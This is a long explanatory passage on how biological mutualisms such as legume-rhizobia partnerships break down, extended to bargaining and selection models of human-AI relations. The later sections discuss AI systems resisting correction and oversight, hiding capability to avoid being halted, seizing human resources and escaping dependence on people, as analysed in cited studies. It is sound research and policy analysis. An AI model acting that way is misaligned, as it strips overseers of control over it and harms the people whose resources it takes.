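Below 0.3, even the good strain harms the plant, although it has not started to cheat and still fixes as much nitrogen for the same carbon. The mediocre strain becomes harmful sooner, below 0.5. A real plant would limit its losses by forming fewer nodules or giving them less carbon.

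### Routes to breakdown

*Pathways to mutualism breakdown* (Sachs and Simms, 2006) describes three ways a mutualism can end: a partner becomes a parasite, a partner abandons the relationship, or the partners go extinct. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) also lists switching to a new partner, in which case the host still gets the service.

Some yucca moths descended from pollinators have become parasites. Extinction is harder to observe, but in simulations by Grasso and colleagues, selection drove populations extinct, a process biologists call Darwinian extinction.

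*Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes bacteria that depended on each other for amino acids. Their mutualism broke down under stresses that threatened both partners. The researchers suggest that self-sufficiency may be the most effective strategy when dependence on a partner limits adaptation.

A host may also abandon a partner because that partner has become scarce. *Partner abundance controls mutualism stability* identified 12 losses of partnerships between plants and ants. They occurred at high altitudes, where ants were scarce, and only in plants that had not specialised on particular ants. These plants may have needed protection as much as before, so abandonment alone is not evidence that a host needed its partner less.

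### Decades of fertiliser

Kiers, West and Denison (2002), in *Mediating Mutualisms*, predicted that fertiliser would favour parasitic root symbionts unless plants imposed sanctions. In 2015, Weese, Heath and colleagues published a test of how fertiliser affects rhizobia in six fields at the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan. Each field had one plot that had received nitrogen for more than two decades and one that had never received any. The researchers collected rhizobia from legume nodules in both plots and grew plants with them in a greenhouse. Plants with bacteria from the fertilised plots produced 17–30% less biomass and had significantly less chlorophyll, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms*.

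Growing the plants in a greenhouse separated the host's immediate response from evolution in the bacteria. A legume in soil that contains nitrate can reduce its support for rhizobia within its own lifetime. If that were the only effect of fertiliser, bacteria from fertilised and unfertilised plots should have been equally helpful in the greenhouse. Both kinds of plot contained the same families of rhizobia, so the difference in helpfulness probably came from evolution within those families.

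In *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen‐fixing rhizobia*, Gordon, Klinger and colleagues (2016) further studied the 63 strains from this research. They note that plasmids can evolve independently of the rest of a bacterium's genome because bacteria exchange them. A plasmid that makes its carrier a poor partner could therefore spread without one bacterial lineage replacing another.

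Worse strains explain only part of the harm to clover. Bedwell and colleagues note that plant growth fell much less in tests of single strains than in tests of whole soil from the plots. In their own greenhouse experiment, plants given soil from fertilised plots produced 55% less biomass, even though none of the plants received nitrogen fertiliser. Clover's main partner was about a third as common, relative to related bacteria, in the fertilised soil, and plants were less likely to form nodules where it was scarce.

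Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to scarcer partners and half to worse ones. Scarcity has the larger effect in their statistical model (0.44 standard deviations of plant biomass, compared with 0.25 for the poor plasmid), but the estimates are too uncertain to show a real difference. Adding more rhizobia might therefore help clover even if the bacteria were not especially good, unless other soil bacteria outcompeted them.

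Neither experiment shows that fertiliser weakened sanctions. *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* (GEMS) notes that nitrogen also reduces light and the number of legumes. Rhizobia that seldom meet a legume gain little from being good partners, however strongly the remaining plants sanction cheats. Schmidt, Weese and Lau found that crop management had little effect on the mutualism, but farming methods also change the soil in ways that could hide an effect of fertiliser.

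### Stricter or more careless?

A plant that needs less nitrogen could become stricter, cutting off nodules it would once have fed, or it could become less careful about which nodules it feeds. Both responses make sense in the worked example because, as nitrogen loses value, the plant gains more by dropping the mediocre strain altogether but loses less by keeping it in place of the good one.

Competition between the strains depends on how differently the plant treats them. Suppose a poor strain leaves 5 descendants for every 10 that a good strain leaves. If the plant halves its support for both, each might leave half as many descendants, but the good strain would still leave twice as many as the poor one. If the plant gives both strains the same small amount of support, the poor strain no longer has a disadvantage.

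Models by West and colleagues predict that soil nitrogen should hardly affect the evolution of nitrogen fixation. But the models assume that fertilised plants still penalise moderately poor strains, and most experiments that found strong sanctions under fertiliser used strains that fixed no nitrogen. In the 2006 soybean experiment with graded levels of fixation, nitrate made the penalty harsher, although Oono and colleagues describe the result as a proportional reduction for both better and worse nodules.

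In 2020, Oono and colleagues tested a mediocre strain that still fixes nitrogen. Rhizobia can store carbon in a compound called PHB, which helps them survive and reproduce. The researchers compared an ordinary strain from common bean with a mutant that cannot make PHB and fixes more nitrogen for the carbon it respires, so here the ordinary strain was the mediocre one. They divided each plant's roots between two halves of a pouch, put one strain in each half, and gave the plants no nitrate or one of two concentrations. After seven weeks, plants at the two extremes had the following averages:

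| | No nitrate | Highest nitrate level |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule weight, efficient strain | 4.3 mg | 1.9 mg |
| Nodule weight, mediocre strain | 3.1 mg | 1.6 mg |
| PHB per bacterium, mediocre strain | 0.17 pg | 0.08 pg |

With nitrate, both strains had smaller nodules and the plants discriminated less between the strains in nodule size. But the mediocre strain also stored less than half as much PHB per bacterium, so it gained less from diverting carbon to its own reserves.

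These two effects could nearly cancel out, leaving the mediocre strain about as likely to spread with nitrate as without it. If both strains have the same number of bacteria per milligram of nodule, each bacterium of the mediocre strain must leave 39% more descendants to match the efficient strain without nitrate, but only 19% more with it. If the benefit of PHB is also proportional to the amount stored, each 0.01 picograms of PHB would have to increase a bacterium's descendants by about 2.3% to make up the difference, with or without nitrate.

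The evidence that beans became less selective is also weak. Without nitrate, the difference in nodule weight was marginally significant, so its disappearance with nitrate could be due to chance. The efficient strain was slow to form nodules. At the highest nitrate level, it had about 28 on plants with both strains, while the mediocre strain had about 98. The beans were still short of nitrogen, and they may have tolerated the mediocre strain for the same reason peas do when poor fixers occupy most of their nodules.

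### Crops bred in fertile soil

Plentiful nitrogen could also affect how the plants evolve. *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation Symbiosis in Legumes* suggests that crops may lose the ability to favour good partners because this ability matters less in nitrogen-rich soil. Breeders might also weaken it by accident when they select for another trait, such as disease resistance, that conflicts with symbiosis.

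In 2007, Kiers and colleagues tested six soybean cultivars that represented 60 years of breeding. *Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions* reports that they exposed the plants to a mixture of effective and ineffective rhizobia and measured how close each cultivar came to its full symbiotic potential. For example, a cultivar that could produce 50 grams of seed with effective rhizobia but produced 40 with the mixture would reach 80% of its potential. Older cultivars came closer to their potential than newer ones.

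This fits the idea that newer soybeans are worse at handling poor partners, but yield does not show why. The newer plants might admit more ineffective bacteria, penalise them less, or suffer more from hosting them.

Domestication does not always weaken the partnership, either. In *Impacts of domestication on the rhizobial mutualism of five legumes*, Millar, Piovia-Scott and Porter grew crops and their wild relatives with and without rhizobia for seven to eight weeks, at six to eight levels of nitrogen. At low nitrogen levels, wild soybean benefited more from rhizobia than domesticated soybean did. Chickpea cultivars stopped forming nodules at lower nitrogen levels than wild chickpeas did. Lentils, peas and peanuts did not differ from their wild relatives in either respect.

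The soybean comparison included only one cultivar, so it is weak evidence about soybeans in general. Each crop and its wild relatives also received only one strain of rhizobia, so the experiment did not test their ability to favour good strains. A crop could lose that ability even if it still benefited from rhizobia as much as its wild relatives do.

### Plants that lost their fungi

In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) studied how partnerships between plants and arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi break down over much longer periods. They collected records of which of 3,736 seed plant species have these fungi and used the plants' family tree to infer where lineages had lost them. The plants' common ancestor almost certainly had the fungi, and most lineages have kept them for more than 350 million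 years. The researchers estimate that plants have completely lost the partnership about 25 times.

The researchers then tested whether losing the fungi was linked to having another source of nutrients. A model that linked the two fitted far better than one that treated them as independent. Plants that had permanently lost the fungi had usually gained either a new partner, such as a different kind of fungus or nitrogen-fixing bacteria, or a way to get nutrients without one, such as trapping insects, parasitising other plants or growing dense clusters of fine roots. The main conclusions held even when the researchers assumed that a quarter of the records were wrong.

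Some plants have neither the fungi nor a known substitute, but all of their lineages reached this state within the last 30 million years. Earlier such lineages may have died out or regained the fungi. Some of the living ones may have undiscovered partners.

The link between having a substitute for the fungi and losing them does not prove that plants dropped the fungi because they needed them less. Some lineages gained a substitute first and then lost the fungi, as that explanation predicts. In others, the fungi disappeared first, and only the plants that soon evolved a substitute survived. Parasitic fungi might also have started some of the changes. But having both the fungi and a substitute was less stable than having just one, which suggests that plants seldom keep two partners that do similar jobs.

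Symbionts can also leave the partnership. Werner and colleagues cite studies of bacterial family trees which found that bacteria rarely stopped being mutualists, and that those that did were more likely to return to living on their own than to become parasites.

### Losing leverage

Threatening to withhold a service gives a partner leverage only if the other party would be worse off without it. In the worked example, a plant that gets 0.8 units of growth from each unit of nitrogen would be 5 units worse off without the good strain, even after saving the carbon it gives that strain. If each unit of nitrogen adds only 0.1 units of growth, the plant would be 2 units better off without the strain. Soil nitrate therefore weakens the bacteria's bargaining position by making their nitrogen less valuable to the plant, much as a second productive nodule weakens it in Akçay and Simms's model. A new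 symbiont could weaken the old one's position permanently.

A plant that needs its rhizobia less gains bargaining power, but it may also lose its ability to penalise poor partners. Suppose each unit of nitrogen is worth 0.4 units of growth and a quarter of the plant's bacteria belong to the mediocre strain. Without sanctions, the plant gains 0.6 units from the partnership. If sanctions left it with only the good strain but used up 0.5 units, it would gain 0.5 units overall. Selection therefore favours plants without sanctions, even though both kinds of plant still benefit from having rhizobia.

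As sanctions become rarer, the mediocre strain can spread. Once it makes up more than about 31% of the bacteria, sanctions become worthwhile again, but they can return only if some plants can still impose them or the ability can evolve again. Otherwise, the mediocre strain may take over, leaving each plant 0.6 units worse off than it would be without rhizobia. Plants could still protect themselves by forming fewer nodules, but this would not make the bacteria better partners unless the plants also favoured good strains over mediocre ones.

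## Leverage between humans and AI systems

A plant with plenty of nitrate in its soil can do without rhizobia, so the bacteria have no leverage over it. Several economists and AI researchers expect people to avoid the bacteria's position as AI becomes more capable, either because AI systems will still need people or because people will stay in charge even if they are not needed. Mohseni (2026) collects these expectations in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* and tests them with a bargaining model.

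### Three reasons for hope

Some hope that people will always have something to offer. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson writes that when AI complements human work, "people remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people's care for one another to give them a lasting advantage over AI. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did every task better, as long as something limits the supply of AI without also limiting people.

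Others expect AI to stay subordinate or law-abiding. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that AI systems will be subservient however intelligent they become, because people set their goals. The economist Robin Hanson trusts in laws that all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own.

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell think the outcome depends on what AI cares about. Hinton argues that an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Russell proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are unsure what they are, and so "will defer to human control actions". Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion and tries to work out how much care, or alignment, people would need from an AI.

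### What exchange can achieve

In the model, humanity and a population of AI systems divide one unit of resources. Mohseni treats the AI as if it pursued goals, which requires no claim about its inner states. There are two reference points for each party:

- **The no-interaction baseline** is what it would have without the other. For people, this is their position before AI. For the AI, it is what it could produce with all the resources and no human contribution.
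- **The disagreement point** is what it would have if bargaining failed. For people, this can be worse than the baseline, because they could lose land, energy or materials to the AI through conflict or competition.

Mutualism requires both parties to do better than their baselines, but bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement points.

An AI's independence is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If that fraction is below 1, the AI has to leave people enough resources to sustain their work in order to reach full output.

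People's payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of the resources and *s* is how productive their resources are compared with before AI. At that time, people had all the resources at a productivity of 1, which gives a payoff of 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need only a quarter of them to get the same payoff.

An AI that does not care about people compares what it keeps by cooperating with what it could produce alone. If its independence is 0.6, it gains by cooperating only if it keeps more than 60% of the resources, so it will give up less than 40%. In general, exchange can benefit both sides only if

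AI independence < 1 − the larger of the share people need to match their old position and the share that sustains their work.

If 5% of the resources are enough to sustain people's work, the limit in this example is 0.75:

| AI independence | Upper limit on people's share | People's payoff at that limit, relative to before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 152% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 126% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 100% |
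| 0.9 | 10% | 52% |

This condition does not depend directly on the AI's capability. If an AI becomes ten times as productive both with and without human help, that help still accounts for the same fraction of its output. Capability matters indirectly, because Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will also need people less.

People could also have leverage if they could damage the AI's output when bargaining fails. At an independence of 0.9, they contribute 10% of full output but need 25% of the resources, so the threatened damage would have to exceed 15% of full output. A threat to destroy 20 units would be enough if full output were 100 units, but not if it grew to 1,000. Even a successful threat would not make the relationship a mutualism, because the AI would keep at most 75% of full output, when it could have produced 90% in a world without people.

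### Bargaining power

The table shows the most people could get, but a strong bargainer can hold them to much less. In the model, the two sides agree on the division that maximises

(people's gain over disagreement)^(1 − *p*) × (the AI's gain over disagreement)^*p*,

where *p* is the AI's bargaining power. It stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to stick to a position.

As *p* approaches 1, people end up with their disagreement payoff or the payoff from the share that sustains their work, whichever is higher. Suppose a breakdown in bargaining would leave people half as well off as they were before AI. A sufficiently strong AI then needs to offer them only about 9.5% of the resources, which also leaves them half as well off. This can happen even if the AI can produce nothing without them, so being indispensable does not ensure that people benefit.

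Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A mutually beneficial exchange was possible in about 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities. In one simulated transition, the AI's bargaining power rose along with its independence, so exchange stopped benefiting people when independence reached about 0.34, before the limit of 0.67.

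Competition between AIs for human partners would help people, but only up to the limits in the table. Rival AIs can outbid each other until the winner offers as much as human help is worth to it, but they will not offer more.

### How much alignment people would need

Once people add nothing to the AI's output and cannot threaten the AI, it will leave them resources only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents alignment as the weight *α*, between 0 and 1, that the AI gives to people's payoff. The AI gives its own output a weight of 1 − *α*.

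Suppose a fully independent AI has all the bargaining power. It will raise people above their old position only if, when they have just reached it, a little more for them is worth more to the AI than the output it gives up:

*α* × people's gain per unit of resources > (1 − *α*) × the AI's output per unit of resources.

In the example, people's gain per unit at that point is 4/*e*, or about 1.47. The middle column below gives the alignment this requires. The last column gives the minimum alignment needed under any form of bargaining, because with less, the AI would prefer a world without people to one where they had a quarter of the resources.

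| AI output per unit of resources | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power | Minimum under any bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.985 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The exact values depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. The rise towards 1 depends on the premise that, as AI grows more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to what people would gain from that unit. Mohseni calls goals with this property insatiable.

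Growth could make this premise false. If resources became 40 times as productive in human hands while the AI's output per unit rose to 100, people would need only 2.5% of the resources, and the required alignment would stay at 0.87. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far, while an open-ended goal can use any amount. The claim that people need nearly perfect alignment depends on this premise. In the runs, about 42% of the combinations where the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability required an alignment of 0.9 or more, and none of the combinations where it did not grow required this much.

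A satiable AI might still resist correction. Suppose people value control over the AI as much as consumption, and no gain in consumption could make up for losing all control. If the AI has all the bargaining power and can fully achieve its goal, it needs an alignment of at least 0.33 to accept oversight that would correct it 25% of the time, and at least 0.64 if oversight would correct it 90% of the time. More effective oversight requires greater alignment because the AI has more to lose by accepting it.

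### Promises made too late

People may be able to stop the transition to a more capable AI while they still have leverage, but this can leave both sides worse off. Suppose people now have a payoff of 60 and the AI has 100. A more capable AI could leave people with 70 and still have 500 for itself, but it could also leave them with only 30. If people expect 30, they will halt the transition and keep their 60. Both sides then miss the better outcome of 70 and 500, because the AI cannot credibly promise today to be generous when it is stronger.

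A binding commitment would solve the problem, but it would have to keep binding an AI that might later outwit its enforcers. Its terms would also reflect the balance of power when the two sides made it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such commitments while people can still halt the transition. People would also need to know when to halt it, and an AI that expects to be stopped has reason to hide its capability.

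Partial alignment can make the problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, people dealing with an AI that had no alignment halted in 65% of possible later situations even though both sides could have gained by continuing. When the AI's alignment was 0.8, this rose to 86%. The better-aligned AI gave people a better deal at the start, so they had more to protect, but it was not aligned enough to match that deal later. These halts disappeared only once alignment passed about 0.995.

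### Who controls what AI needs

The examples so far treat people as a single bargaining party. Suppose instead that two identical groups can each supply what an AI needs. Each had a payoff of 100 before AI and would have 50 without a deal. If one asks for 80, the other can win the deal by asking for 79, and they undercut each other until they are asking for only 50. The birds competing for a place in the snake's nest lost their gains in the same way. An AI could therefore depend entirely on human labour and still leave every group of workers worse off than before AI.

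Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls an input with no substitute, or to a coalition that controls the whole supply. In Mohseni's example, 5% of the population controls the computing an AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until AI independence passes 0.92. The rest need an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when independence is only 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the rest have less bargaining power and would lose more if bargaining failed. If they matched the elite on both, they would also need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

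Control of chips and data centres could therefore preserve leverage over AI without protecting most people, who would depend on how the controlling group treated them. The same is true if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, as LeCun hopes. People would then be bargaining with whoever controls the tool, and alignment would mean how much that group cares about everyone else.

### Feedback, choice and sanctions

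The biological mechanisms have rough counterparts here, but different parties hold them:

| Party | What it can do | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Choose which models to train and copy, and retire bad ones | Competitors that keep using such models, or AI that develops its own successors |
| Suppliers of computing | Withhold chips, data centres or power | Other suppliers, or AI that can run the supply chain itself |
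| Customers | Switch to another AI system | A lack of alternatives, or dependence on one system |
| Governments | Refuse permission, impose fines or limit data centres | Penalties that are small relative to what AI produces |
| AI systems | Withhold work that people rely on, or choose among human suppliers | People who can do without them or switch systems |

Customers and developers exercise partner choice when they select among AI systems. Developers impose something like a host sanction when they retire a model for behaving badly, and governments and computing suppliers can also penalise a system already in use. But these parties may want different things. A developer may keep a model that is profitable but harmful to others.

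Partner fidelity feedback works without anyone enforcing it, because the AI depends on human work. If people become too poor to maintain the institutions and infrastructure an AI needs, its output falls. This gives the AI a reason to keep people productive, but not to keep them as well off as before. In the example, feedback protects only the 5% of resources that sustains people's work, and it disappears once the AI is fully independent.

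Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more optimistic that people and AI systems can keep depending on each other. AI systems need people for data, energy, maintenance, evaluation and legal permission, while people use AI for prediction, memory and physical help. Chakraborty proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which both sides benefit and institutions keep AI's actions reversible and open to challenge. Developers, organisations that use AI, regulators and the public would share oversight, so that no single failure would remove it.

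Chakraborty simulated this arrangement from a grid of starting points with different levels of AI development and governance. About 52.5% of them led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state where both sides gained little. Starting points with highly developed AI tended to lead to domination. A baseline run with moderate governance scored 0.99 on an index of coexistence. The score was 0.32 without governance and 0.35 with too much governance, which held back useful AI development.

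These simulations test whether the model behaves consistently, not how likely each outcome is in reality. They also assume that each side supplies something the other needs. They can therefore suggest how to govern a relationship of mutual dependence, but they are not evidence against Mohseni's argument that the dependence may end.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that reciprocity makes sense for an AI only while people can benefit it. Once they no longer can, he compares their position to that of ravens, with which humans rarely cooperate. He also considers deliberately making AIs dependent on people. Very unequal partnerships do exist in nature. The algae in reef-building corals pass on as much as 90% of the organic material they make, and in return receive shelter and the compounds they need for photosynthesis. But highly capable AIs might work more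 efficiently without people.

Developers could design AIs that function properly only if people are doing well, or that need people in order to spread. Hendrycks calls this an "artificial imposition" and expects AIs under evolutionary pressure to get around it eventually. In Mohseni's terms, it would keep independence low. This could work for a while, but a developer that removed the restriction might gain an advantage over its competitors.

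### Will people stay needed?

Smith's case for human jobs rests on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. In his example, a fixed amount of computing can provide $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of engineering, while a human doctor can provide $200 worth of care in the same time. The computing is better used for engineering, so the human doctor sees the patient even though the AI could provide care worth five times as much.

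In this example, the human adds $200 to the AI's $2,000, or about 9% of the total. If AI owned its output and the same proportions held across the economy, its independence would be about 0.91. Exchange could then restore people's old position only if AI had made resources more than 11 times as productive. Smith assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, which would make them much better off. But he worries that ownership could be very unequal and that AI might eventually demand to own itself. *Why I'm worried about job loss* also points out that comparative advantage does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

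People may also keep finding new kinds of work. Smith notes that the typical American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation, and that nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950. Mohseni accepts that if new human tasks keep appearing, AI's dependence on people need not end. Past automation is some evidence against the assumption that AI will become independent, although earlier machines could not also learn the new tasks.

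Smith's exception, competition for energy and land, may matter more than jobs. Horses were still good at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but they took up urban land and human effort that had become more valuable elsewhere. If AI's owners can turn ever more energy into computing, they might bid up its price until people cannot afford food or fuel. In the 2026 version of his Noahpinion post, Smith calls for limits on data centres so that AI leaves enough land and energy for people. Such limits would use government power to protect people's disagreement point (what they have if no bargain is reached), whatever happened to the value of their work.

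### Rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Their reason is human safety, not AI welfare. An AI that could keep what it earned would have a reason to make many small deals with people, and those deals would be worth more to both sides than conflict.

An AI's incentive to keep the peace with people depends on trade with them remaining valuable. Suppose an AI could gain 100 units by seizing people's resources, or 10 units a year by trading with them for 20 years. Trade is worth 200 units, so the AI gains more by keeping the peace. If people's help becomes worth only 2 units a year, trade is worth 40 units and the incentive is gone. The published version of the article, Salib and Goldstein (2026), sets aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything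 from humans", as Mohseni notes.

Laws could still protect people by penalizing an AI for conflict, if the penalties stayed large relative to its output. But if people lost their leverage, something else would have to enforce those laws. Mohseni argues that this would have to be either another AI, whose own alignment would then matter, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

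Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which AIs spread. The disagreement with supporters of AI rights is partly about which rights to grant. A right not to be deleted would remove a developer's strongest sanction, but an AI that could own property would have something a court could take away.

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that legal freedom would reduce an AI's incentive to deceive people, because it could pursue its goals openly. He also argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, they will be no worse off than before AI. The mutualism would end in that case. An AI that isn't hostile could still leave people worse off by outbidding them for land and energy.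 Whether it would do so again depends on whether its goals are satiable.

### Mitochondria and horses

Some very unequal partners in biology have stayed together, such as cells and their mitochondria, and people and domesticated animals. Mohseni gives two reasons why such relationships last, one of which is that the stronger partner sometimes still needs the weaker one. When that need ends, the weaker partner can decline or disappear. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential job, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

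In other partnerships, the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes moved to the cell's nucleus long ago, which gave the host control. Farmers decide which of their animals breed. These partnerships can be stable, but the stronger partner sets the terms, so they give little reason to hope that people would keep their independence alongside a much more capable AI.

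For now, AI is closer to the domesticated partner, because developers decide which models to copy and which to retire. Hendrycks warns that people will have less influence over the next generation of AIs if AI systems take over its development.

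## Rewarding and penalising AI systems

A legume responds to its rhizobia as a single plant, but the developers, customers, computing suppliers and governments that can reward or penalise AI systems act separately. Their responses favour systems that benefit people only if the rewards go to those systems and the penalties go to others.

### Who holds the levers

| Lever | Who holds it | Does it single out systems that behave badly? |
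|---|---|---|
| Retraining a model | Its developer | Yes, if the developer has noticed the behaviour |
| Withdrawing a model | Its developer, or a company that runs copies of it | Yes, if its behaviour is the reason |
| Refusing release | The developer, or a government with the legal power | Yes, if the decision depends on how the model behaves |
| Switching supplier | Customers | Only if customers can see the behaviour and care about it |
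| Withholding computing | Chip makers, data centres, and governments that control exports | Rarely, because it affects all of a developer's models |
| Legal blocks and liability | Legislatures, regulators and courts | It depends on what the law penalises |

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, wants governments to have more of these powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of development. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the most advanced models. The government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company,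 if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies could not use a model with much greater capabilities than earlier ones to improve future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation in the United States has largely stalled, although that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Meanwhile, Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it paused model launches and gave outside evaluators access similar to employees'. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more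 capable ones.

Delays like these apply to a model however it behaves, so they are not sanctions in the biological sense. They resemble the response of a fertilised legume, which shuts down good nodules along with bad ones. The delays may still give people time to judge a model before relying on it, though perhaps not much. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The same modelling suggests that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

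Liability is more selective. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. The penalty falls on the company, which gives it a reason to retrain or withdraw the model.

People can also exercise partner choice among developers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He is an executive describing his own company's influence, and he accepts that commercial competition also works against such practices.

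### Selection among AI lineages

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model how such human responses could affect which AI systems spread. The model's basic unit is an instance, a fixed amount of computing that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share an inherited way of behaving, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance earns resources, such as revenue, that can pay for more instances. A self-directed instance uses all of these resources to multiply, while an aligned one gives up a fraction *c* of them to provide a service to people. Alignment here means what a system does, whereas in Mohseni's bargaining model it means how much the system cares about people.

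Instances of one lineage share software, hardware and infrastructure, so they can all fail at once. This happens in each cycle with probability *p*, and afterwards the lineage continues only if humans restore its instances or it can restore them itself. Humans restore an aligned instance with probability *s*, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so they are equally likely to restore either when *s* is 0.5.

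Aligned behaviour slows a lineage's growth in normal cycles but protects it when it fails. Suppose the chance of a failure is 2%, alignment uses up 10% of an instance's resources, humans judge perfectly and no lineage can restore itself. If lineages start at the same size and go through 100 cycles with two failures, they compare as follows:

| Share of behaviour that is aligned | Growth lost in each normal cycle | Instances restored after a failure | Final size, relative to the 20% lineage |
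|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 28% |
| 20% | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 0.6% |

The self-directed lineage dies out at the first failure, while the fully aligned one survives both failures but falls far behind between them. Alignment works like insurance, and moderately aligned lineages grow fastest. The AI systems don't need to plan this, because lineages that happen to behave this way become more common.

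### Why shared benefits are not enough

A thriving human population can support more AI, but that support is available to a helpful lineage's rivals too. Suppose one lineage's services double the number of instances that humans can restore after a failure. If humans do not distinguish between lineages, a rival that provides no service also has twice as many instances restored, without giving up the 10% of its resources that the aligned lineage gives up in every normal cycle. Doubling the restored instances of both lineages does not change the ratio between them, so the aligned lineage's share still falls in every normal cycle.

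As with the ten strains on one host, an AI lineage may be unable to survive without people and still gain nothing over its rivals by helping them. Selection favours alignment only if people respond differently to the lineages that help than to those that don't.

### How accurate the judging has to be

If humans restore instances but offer no other reward, selection favours an aligned share of

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *k*)/(2*s* − 1),

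where *k* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, relative to human capacity. If the result is negative, the share is zero. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second is the protection that self-directed instances get anyway, either because humans restore them by mistake or because the lineage restores itself.

With a failure probability of 0.02, an alignment cost of 0.1 and no self-restoration, the first term is 0.20. At an accuracy of 0.9, the second term is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.12. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves 0.08.

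| Targeting accuracy | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Below about 0.855 | 0 |

Humans who judged correctly 85% of the time would therefore not favour any alignment. Restoring more instances would not help, because when lineages cannot restore themselves, the result does not depend on the amount of human restoration.

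Self-restoration weakens alignment further. With the same numbers, even perfect judging favours no alignment once a lineage's own capacity reaches about 20% of human capacity. A lineage could reach that point by investing in its own recovery, or without any new technology if the AI population grew until a fixed amount of human help was spread too thinly.

Rewards in normal cycles can achieve much more. Suppose humans also give extra resources to instances they judge to be aligned, equal to a fraction *B* of an instance's normal yield. Selection favours full alignment if

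(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*.

Lo and Zhao note that targeting accuracy plays a role here similar to relatedness in the evolution of cooperation. A reward of 12.5% is enough at an accuracy of 0.9, and 20% is enough at 0.75, where restoration alone favours no alignment. In this model, routine support for good systems can therefore make up for judgements that would be too inaccurate if people responded only to rare failures.

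The formula for restoration also assumes that instances of a lineage behave independently, but copies of one model may behave alike. If they all took the same action in each cycle, a lineage could no longer reduce its risk by mixing the two behaviours. With the numbers above and no rewards, selection would favour full alignment if accuracy exceeded about 99.4%, and no alignment otherwise.

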